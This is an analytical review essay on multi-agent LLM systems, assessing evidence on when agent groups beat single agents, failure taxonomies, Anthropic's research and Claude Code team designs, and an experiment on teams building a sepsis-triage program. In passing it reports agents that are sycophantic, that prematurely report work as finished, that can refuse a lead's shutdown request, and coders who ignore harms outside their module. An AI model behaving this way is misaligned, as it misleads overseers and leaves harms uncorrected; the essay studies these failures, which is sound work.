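The best-known result of the study is that groups rarely help once a single agent scores above about 45 per cent. The number comes from a regression that predicts each configuration's score from 19 terms, which include the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents. If $z$ is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average, adding agents changes the prediction in proportion to

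$$0.040 - 0.236\,z,$$

which reaches zero at $z \approx 0.17$. Kim and colleagues convert this to a score of about 45 per cent. A positive $z$ lies above the average, however, and the single-agent scores in the results table average about 46 per cent, so the threshold should be slightly higher.

The estimate is also very imprecise. The margin of error for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that uncertainty alone could move the crossing from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to almost 0.7 above it. The calculation also holds overhead and redundancy fixed, although both change whenever a designer adds agents.

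The 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, so they are not 260 independent observations. When Kim and colleagues accounted for this, the p-value of the term behind the threshold (−0.236) rose from 0.004 to 0.105, so the term was no longer statistically significant. The term for the single agent's score alone remained significant, and they cite this as support for the threshold. But that term's coefficient is positive, which shows only that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for a group.

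They also checked the threshold on 16 pairings of a model with software repair or command-line tasks, and it correctly predicted whether a group would beat the single agent in 15 of them. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that this check used whichever of the four groups did best in each pairing. With 20 tasks per system, luck can raise the best score a lot. If four groups each had a true success rate of 45 per cent and independent errors, the best would score about 11 points above that on average.

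A user has to choose a design before seeing the results. For a user who always chose the centralised group, the published scores imply that the threshold would have been right in 12 of the 16 pairings. The centralised group won only five of the nine pairings where the single agent scored below 45 per cent. The rule has better support at 45 per cent or above, where even the best of the four groups beat the single agent in only one of seven pairings.

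Yang and Shi also prove that noise can produce a pattern like this. After an unlucky run, a single agent's score is too low and the group seems to gain. After a lucky run, the group seems to lose. Let $\beta$ be the true effect of the single agent's ability on the gain from adding agents, and $\lambda$ the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from ability and not luck. A line fitted to measured gains against measured single-agent scores then has a slope that tends to

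$$\lambda\beta - (1-\lambda).$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$, the slope is −0.2 even if ability has no effect at all.

Kim and colleagues fitted scores instead of gains, but their regression may have a similar weakness. If each baseline came from the same runs as the single-agent results, it predicted those results perfectly and the groups' results only roughly. Noise would then make the fitted single-agent and group scores cross near the average baseline, about where they found their threshold. Noise probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because four of the benchmarks had 50 to 100 tasks. In the journal version, they call the threshold a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal principle.

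### Tool-heavy tasks

Kim and colleagues also conclude that groups do worse than a single agent on tasks with many tools, but their raw scores give this little support. Workbench, whose tasks include managing email and calendars, has 16 tools, the most of any benchmark in the study. On it, the decentralised group beat the single agent by 3.5 points, and the centralised and hybrid groups scored within a point of the single agent. The groups fell furthest behind on PlanCraft, which has four tools.

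The statistical evidence that tool-heavy tasks favour a single agent is a negative coefficient (−0.096) on the number of tools multiplied by efficiency (the success rate divided by the relative number of turns). Taken literally, this means that efficient designs do relatively worse as the number of tools grows. The single agent is the most efficient of the five designs, so the term actually favours groups on tool-heavy tasks. It also loses significance once the analysis allows for the six benchmarks (p = 0.205). For a task with 16 tools, Kim and colleagues recommend the decentralised group.

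### What the error factors measure

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent groups, 7.8 in decentralised groups, 5.1 in hybrid groups and 4.4 in centralised groups. In a January 2026 article for Google, two of the researchers described this factor as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, and argued that an orchestrator catches errors before they spread.

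Single agents failed on about 53 per cent of tasks, so independent groups could not have given 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent groups failed on 63 per cent and centralised groups on 54 per cent. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates between groups and single agents at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their larger factors, including the 17.2 for independent groups, are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the token records of the runs. However, when they classified the errors by type, they found no coordination failures in independent groups, so it is unclear what the 17.2 measures. The factor also did not significantly predict scores (p = 0.658).

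The classification of errors is better evidence that a central check helps. The rate of errors in which an agent ignored facts it had already established was 24.1 per cent in independent groups and 8.3 per cent in centralised ones. For self-contradictions, the rates were 16.8 and 9.1 per cent. But overall, this checking only brought the centralised groups back to about the single agent's level. The independent group is also a weak comparison because nothing in it compares the three outputs. A vote or a judge might have removed many of the same errors.

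### Predicting the best design

The regression explains about 37 per cent (give or take 17 points) of the variance in scores it was not fitted to. A simpler version with only model capability, tools and agents explains 36 per cent, so the other 16 parameters add almost nothing. In January 2026, with only four benchmarks and 180 configurations, Kim and colleagues reported 51 per cent.

Even so, the regression picked the best of the five designs for 87 per cent of held-out configurations, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice. The two results are compatible because choosing a design only requires the right ranking, not accurate scores. But the held-out configurations came from benchmarks used to fit the regression, so the 87 per cent does not apply to a new kind of task.

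New models were a harder test of the regression. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on web research, and for all three the regression predicted that the hybrid group would do best, with 56 per cent. The hybrid group scored 39, 44 and 40 per cent respectively, and a centralised or decentralised group did best with each model.

The simple threshold did better. GPT-5.2 scored exactly 45 per cent alone and gained only 3 points from the best group. The two Gemini models scored 36 and 34 per cent alone and gained 14 points each. These gains are again for the best of four groups, but picking the best of four would not usually produce a 14-point gain on 100 tasks by itself.

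### Agents that serve customers

Yang and Shi tested the 45 per cent threshold on customer conversations, which none of the six benchmarks includes. An agent had to follow the written policy of an airline, shop or telephone company while a language model played the customer. The centralised group had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that operated the database and a policy adviser. Yang and Shi registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations with six models.

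The comparison matched output tokens rather than total tokens. In the pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so a limit on total tokens would mostly have penalized the group for resending the same text. The group could write up to four times as many tokens as the single agent used in a fairly long conversation (the 75th percentile).

The group did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 pairings of a model and a company that passed the technical checks, and tied in the other. Two pairings, both with the telephone company, were clearly below the threshold, where groups should help. In these, GPT-5 nano completed 32.7 per cent of tasks alone and 19.3 per cent as a group, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 34.0 per cent alone and 12.0 per cent as a group.

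About three quarters of the group's total loss came from conversations in which it ran out of tokens. Without the token limit, the Flash-Lite group matched the single agent but wrote 5.5 times as many tokens. The GPT-5 nano group still lost to the single agent by 10 points.

Yang and Shi disclose a serious flaw in the group. The orchestrator planned without seeing the definitions of the database agent's tools, so it sometimes told that agent to use tools that did not exist. When the orchestrator ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only 25 per cent of the time, against the 90 per cent that the study plan required. Showing the orchestrator the definitions raised this to 72 per cent in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not rerun the experiment. The result therefore shows that this group failed, but a better-built one might do better.

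Another test helps separate the effect of planning from that of dividing the work. One agent planned and reviewed every step in a single conversation, with the same token limit as the group. It completed 36.0 per cent of the telephone tasks with Flash-Lite, three times the group's score, and 27.3 per cent with GPT-5 nano, 8 percentage points more than the group. This agent could see the tool definitions, which may explain part of its lead.

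The choice of simulated customer also affected the results. The tie came from GPT-5 nano on the airline tasks, where the single agent scored 42.7 per cent. When a different model played the customer, the group beat the single agent by 10 points, the only clear gain in the study. The data were too noisy to show whether groups help less as the single agent improves.

### Sharing results without discussion

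Groups of newer models have made larger gains when the agents do not read everything the others write. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared store of messages in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*. An agent can publish a finding, search the store or open a particular message. Each search returns a limited number of messages, ranked by how well they match the search and how often other agents have cited them. The agents have no roles and do not talk to each other directly.

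Increasing the number of agents from one to sixteen raised the BrowseComp-Plus score of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, from 38.1 to 65.3 per cent. Adding agents to a debate improved scores little and sometimes lowered them. On software repair, four agents with a shared store matched the 80.0 per cent score of eight separate agents while using about half the tokens.

Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model, also gained. On BrowseComp-Plus, at about 3.5 million tokens per question, eight agents with a shared store scored 79.8 per cent, eight debating agents scored 73.0 and four separate agents scored 72.0. These scores are far above 45 per cent, so a high score does not by itself rule out a benefit from more agents. The 45 per cent threshold may apply mainly to groups whose members spend much of their budget reading one another's messages.

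Coding work is harder to divide among agents. In *CooperBench* (2026), cooperating coding agents did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the best agents lost nearly half their capability when working in pairs.

Searching code for security flaws is easier to divide, because one agent's missed flaw does not spoil another agent's work. Anthropic compared a coordinating swarm with independent agents, each assigned an area to search. In the core parts of the code, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. They found only 12 flaws in common, so running both found far more than running either alone.

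Training may make coordination more efficient. In *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), models that learned to delegate research to sub-agents improved on five benchmarks, while tokens per question rose only from about 330,700 to 336,900. Kim and colleagues used models without further training, so some of the losses they measured may come from poor delegation that training could correct.

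## What records of runs and deployed systems show

Unlike a benchmark score, a transcript can show where a group of agents went wrong. It rarely establishes why, because nobody reran the task with one thing changed, and usually nobody gave it to a single agent either. Companies' accounts of the multi-agent products they sell lack the same comparisons. They are still useful for learning what a group costs in ordinary use and how a working product determines that it has finished, which most experiments don't cover.

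### Fourteen kinds of failure

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected more than 30 transcripts from each of five frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, on the kinds of task each framework was built for. The transcripts averaged over 15,000 lines each. Starting without a list of errors, the annotators wrote down whatever went wrong, compared notes, and merged the notes into named failures until they found no new ones in further transcripts.

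Three annotators then labelled the same transcripts separately, five at a time. Their agreement was low at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They rewrote, split and merged the definitions, and in later rounds reached 0.88. That is high, but it was measured on 15 transcripts, among three people who had written the definitions together. A language model, OpenAI's o1, agreed with the human labels with a kappa of 0.77, and 0.79 on two frameworks that the annotators had not used to build the list. Labelling with the model made it possible to cover far more runs, and the latest version of the study includes 1,642 from seven frameworks.

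| Group | Failures | Share of labels, about 200 runs | Share of labels, 1,642 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Ignoring the task's requirements, ignoring one's role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop | 41.8% | 44.2% |
| Between agents | Restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent, acting against one's own reasoning | 36.9% | 32.3% |
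| Checking | Ending too early, missing or incomplete checks, wrong checks | 21.3% | 23.5% |

In the larger set, 12.4 per cent of the labels are for not knowing when to stop, 6.2 per cent for ending too early, 8.2 per cent for missing or incomplete checks and 9.1 per cent for wrong checks. Together, these stopping and checking problems make up about 36 per cent of the labels. One run can have several labels, so this is not the share of runs that failed for these reasons.

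In ChatDev, a simulated software company, agents wrote a chess program that passed their review but broke the rules of chess. The review was the wrong check for this error, because a reviewer can find unfinished code by reading it but has to play the game to find an illegal move. In another ChatDev run, the chief product officer ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Any signal that one agent can send on behalf of everyone, such as AgentVerse's "[END]", has this weakness.

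Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev. Clearer role instructions raised the share of correct programs from 25.0 to 34.4 per cent, and a change to the framework's structure raised it to 40.6 per cent. These figures would fit a set of 32 tasks, which would mean the repairs produced three and five more correct programs, respectively. Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models alone will not remove these failures, because many come from how the group is organised. This may be right, but their runs used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 and had no single-agent control, and an agent working alone can also repeat steps, forget a requirement or approve its own bad work.

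### How far the labels can be trusted

Common failures are not necessarily harmful. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same labels to agents that carry out investigations and compared failed runs with successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71 per cent of failed runs and 59 per cent of successful ones, while wrong checks appeared in 66 per cent and 14 per cent. The gap in wrong checks was also large for Kimi K2 (83 against 43) and GPT-OSS-120B (94 against 50). Part of this gap comes from the definition, because an agent that submits a wrong answer after checking it has made a wrong check, whatever caused the original mistake.

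*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) examined failed runs in which an agent could consult a stronger model. On software repair, ignored advice became a common failure when the working agent did not decide when to get help. Checking failures were common in every condition. A compulsory critique round also gives an agent advice at a time it did not choose.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports on 3,211 labelled failed runs. A sample of 50 runs was enough to find every broad category of failure, but it took about 2,000 to find nearly all of the 26 specific ones. Among the rarest were sycophancy and refusal to revise, which might worry designers of critique rounds most. Both may be more common than transcripts show, because an agent that gives in to a wrong argument normally writes down a reason for doing so, and Batra and colleagues found that such reasons often came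 after the choice.

Automatic labellers also disagree on why runs fail. In *MAESTRO* (2026), three more models disagreed even when given each run's final answer and the correct answer. The shares in the table above are best read as a rough ranking of what to look for.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's research product uses a lead agent, which plans the work and starts subagents to search in parallel. In the version the company described in June 2025, each subagent has its own context window and reports to the lead, and the subagents do not communicate with one another. The lead reads the results and either starts more subagents or stops. A separate agent then matches the claims in the report to their sources.

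One model therefore decides both how many agents to start and when to stop, and early versions did this badly. Some started 50 subagents for a simple query, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, or carried on when they already had enough. Anthropic then wrote rules of thumb into the lead's prompt. A simple fact should take one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison might take 2 to 4 subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might take more than 10 subagents. Anthropic wrote these rules once and the lead uses them to choose the number of agents for each question, whereas AgentVerse's users have to set that number for each task.

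The subagents' instructions mattered too. When the lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The lead now has to give every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and a clear boundary. These instructions describe the work without assigning an expert persona, which fits the experiments in which roles helped by dividing tasks.

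The group that beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on the company's internal test used Claude Opus 4 as its lead and Claude Sonnet 4 for its subagents. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group split the list among its subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched one company after another and failed. Such tasks suit a group unusually well because subagents can search for each company's board independently.

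Anthropic's groups of agents use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat and nearly four times as many as a single agent. Like Epoch AI, Anthropic attributes the groups' gain over a single agent mainly to the extra tokens, but it also says that moving to Claude Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the token budget of the older Sonnet 3.7 did. It recommends groups only for valuable tasks with many parallel parts, and it considered most coding a poor fit at the time.

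The developers also tried a panel of judges, each grading a different part of the output, but a single model call with one prompt gave the most consistent scores and the closest match to human ones. People still caught problems that automatic tests missed, such as the agents' tendency to choose content farms over academic papers.

### Agent teams in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can run a team whose members message each other directly. The feature is experimental and off by default, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. The lead chooses the number of teammates unless the user specifies one. There is no hard limit, but Anthropic recommends starting with three to five teammates and giving each five or six tasks, so 15 independent tasks would call for three teammates. It recommends a single session for sequential tasks or edits to the same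 file.

Token use grows in proportion to the number of active teammates. Anthropic says Claude Code costs large companies an average of about 13 dollars per developer per active day, and below 30 dollars for 90 per cent of users. These figures cover all use of the tool, so they do not show how much a team adds to the cost.

The team works through a shared list of tasks, each marked as pending, in progress or completed. A teammate that runs out of work reports to the lead. The lead can ask it to shut down, and the teammate can refuse and explain why. Two known faults resemble the failures that Cemri and colleagues counted. The lead sometimes treats the work as finished while tasks remain, and teammates sometimes fail to mark a finished task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it. The suggested remedy for stopping early is for the user to tell the lead to keep going.

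A developer can also attach a program that runs whenever an agent marks a task as completed. The program can reject the completion and send feedback, for example if the tests fail. This is a firmer stopping rule than an agent's own statement, because the agent cannot get past the check by claiming that the work is done. Claude Code also requires a teammate in planning mode to send its plan to the lead before it edits anything. The software approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reading it, so the approval carries no information about the plan's quality.

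One use Anthropic suggests is a debate in which the user asks five teammates to investigate why an app closes after one message and to try to disprove each other's theories. Anthropic expects the surviving theory to be much more likely to be the real cause, but offers no measurements. Debugging suits debate because a teammate can run the app to test a theory, whereas agents in most of the debate experiments could rely only on each other's text.

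### Who checks the whole

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, read transcripts and ran an experiment. They borrowed tasks from Shen, Zhu and colleagues, who had found that groups of individually well-behaved agents could act worse together. In one task, the agents build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than 1,000 dollars per patient on average. It cannot do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis, and treating only 27 of them at 4,000 dollars each while discharging the other 73 patients at 500 dollars each costs an average of 1,445 dollars per patient. The agents must therefore decide which goal to prioritize.

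In one experiment, a program to identify sepsis cases was written either by a single agent or by a team in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders, all running on the same model. Each arrangement ran about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On the second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so the size of the gap on one task did not predict its size on the other.

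Srinivasan and colleagues then had a model read each transcript and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. Coders who noticed a problem outside their own module more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to somebody else, much as bystanders do in an emergency. The table gives each arrangement's gain over the plain team in percentage points, averaged across the models. The middle column shows the sepsis gain that remains after statistically adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing.

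| Arrangement | Sepsis | Sepsis, after adjustment | News recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 12.0 | 8.5 |

The safety lead is one of the eight coders, whom the manager makes responsible for the safety of the finished program and allows to edit any file. The safety specification is a document the manager writes before dividing the work. The specification hardly changed how often anyone tested the program, so it probably worked by making each coder more cautious. Using both was most reliable on both tasks. Each helped unevenly on its own, and the lead alone added almost nothing on the recommender.

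The evidence for this explanation is also stronger for sepsis than for the recommender, where the same adjustment removed only 16 per cent of the single agent's advantage, a reduction that was not statistically significant. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels, although it had to quote evidence for each one. The arrangements were assigned at random, so their effects on the scores are causal, but the behaviours were only observed, so their link to the scores may not be causal.

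The two goals conflict here, so a higher safety score does not necessarily mean better work. With Mythos Preview, the team with a safety lead scored 19 points above the single agent on sepsis, but catching more cases usually means treating more patients who are well. In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom made plainly unethical requests. With an independent ethics lead, Opus 4.1 teams wrote proposals that scored higher than the single agent's on ethics, as judged by a model.

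### What this means for critics

Review, the standard job of a critic, did not reliably close the gap, whether or not reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Srinivasan and colleagues required a reviewer's approval for every subtask and tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the manager, each with and without that instruction. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible, or telling them to pass concerns up to the manager, did not work reliably either.

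Unlike these reviewers, the safety lead is responsible for the final result and can change it. The experiment did not vary these two differences separately, so either could matter more. But a reviewer who approves one module at a time can approve all eight without anyone running the complete program, and a coder whose work has passed review has less reason to check it again.

AgentVerse's code reviewers have even less evidence to judge by, because they cannot run the code. Critics who cannot test the work can also do harm. Chen and colleagues saw wrong criticism make agents abandon right answers. A framework that keeps a critic would do better to make one agent responsible for testing the finished result against the original request, give it the tools to do so, and let it fix what it finds or keep the run going. Otherwise a run can end merely because every agent has stopped. In the software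 that Srinivasan and colleagues built for their experiments, a run ends when no agent has a task or message waiting, when time runs out, or when it reaches a cap on rounds, whether or not anyone has checked the work.
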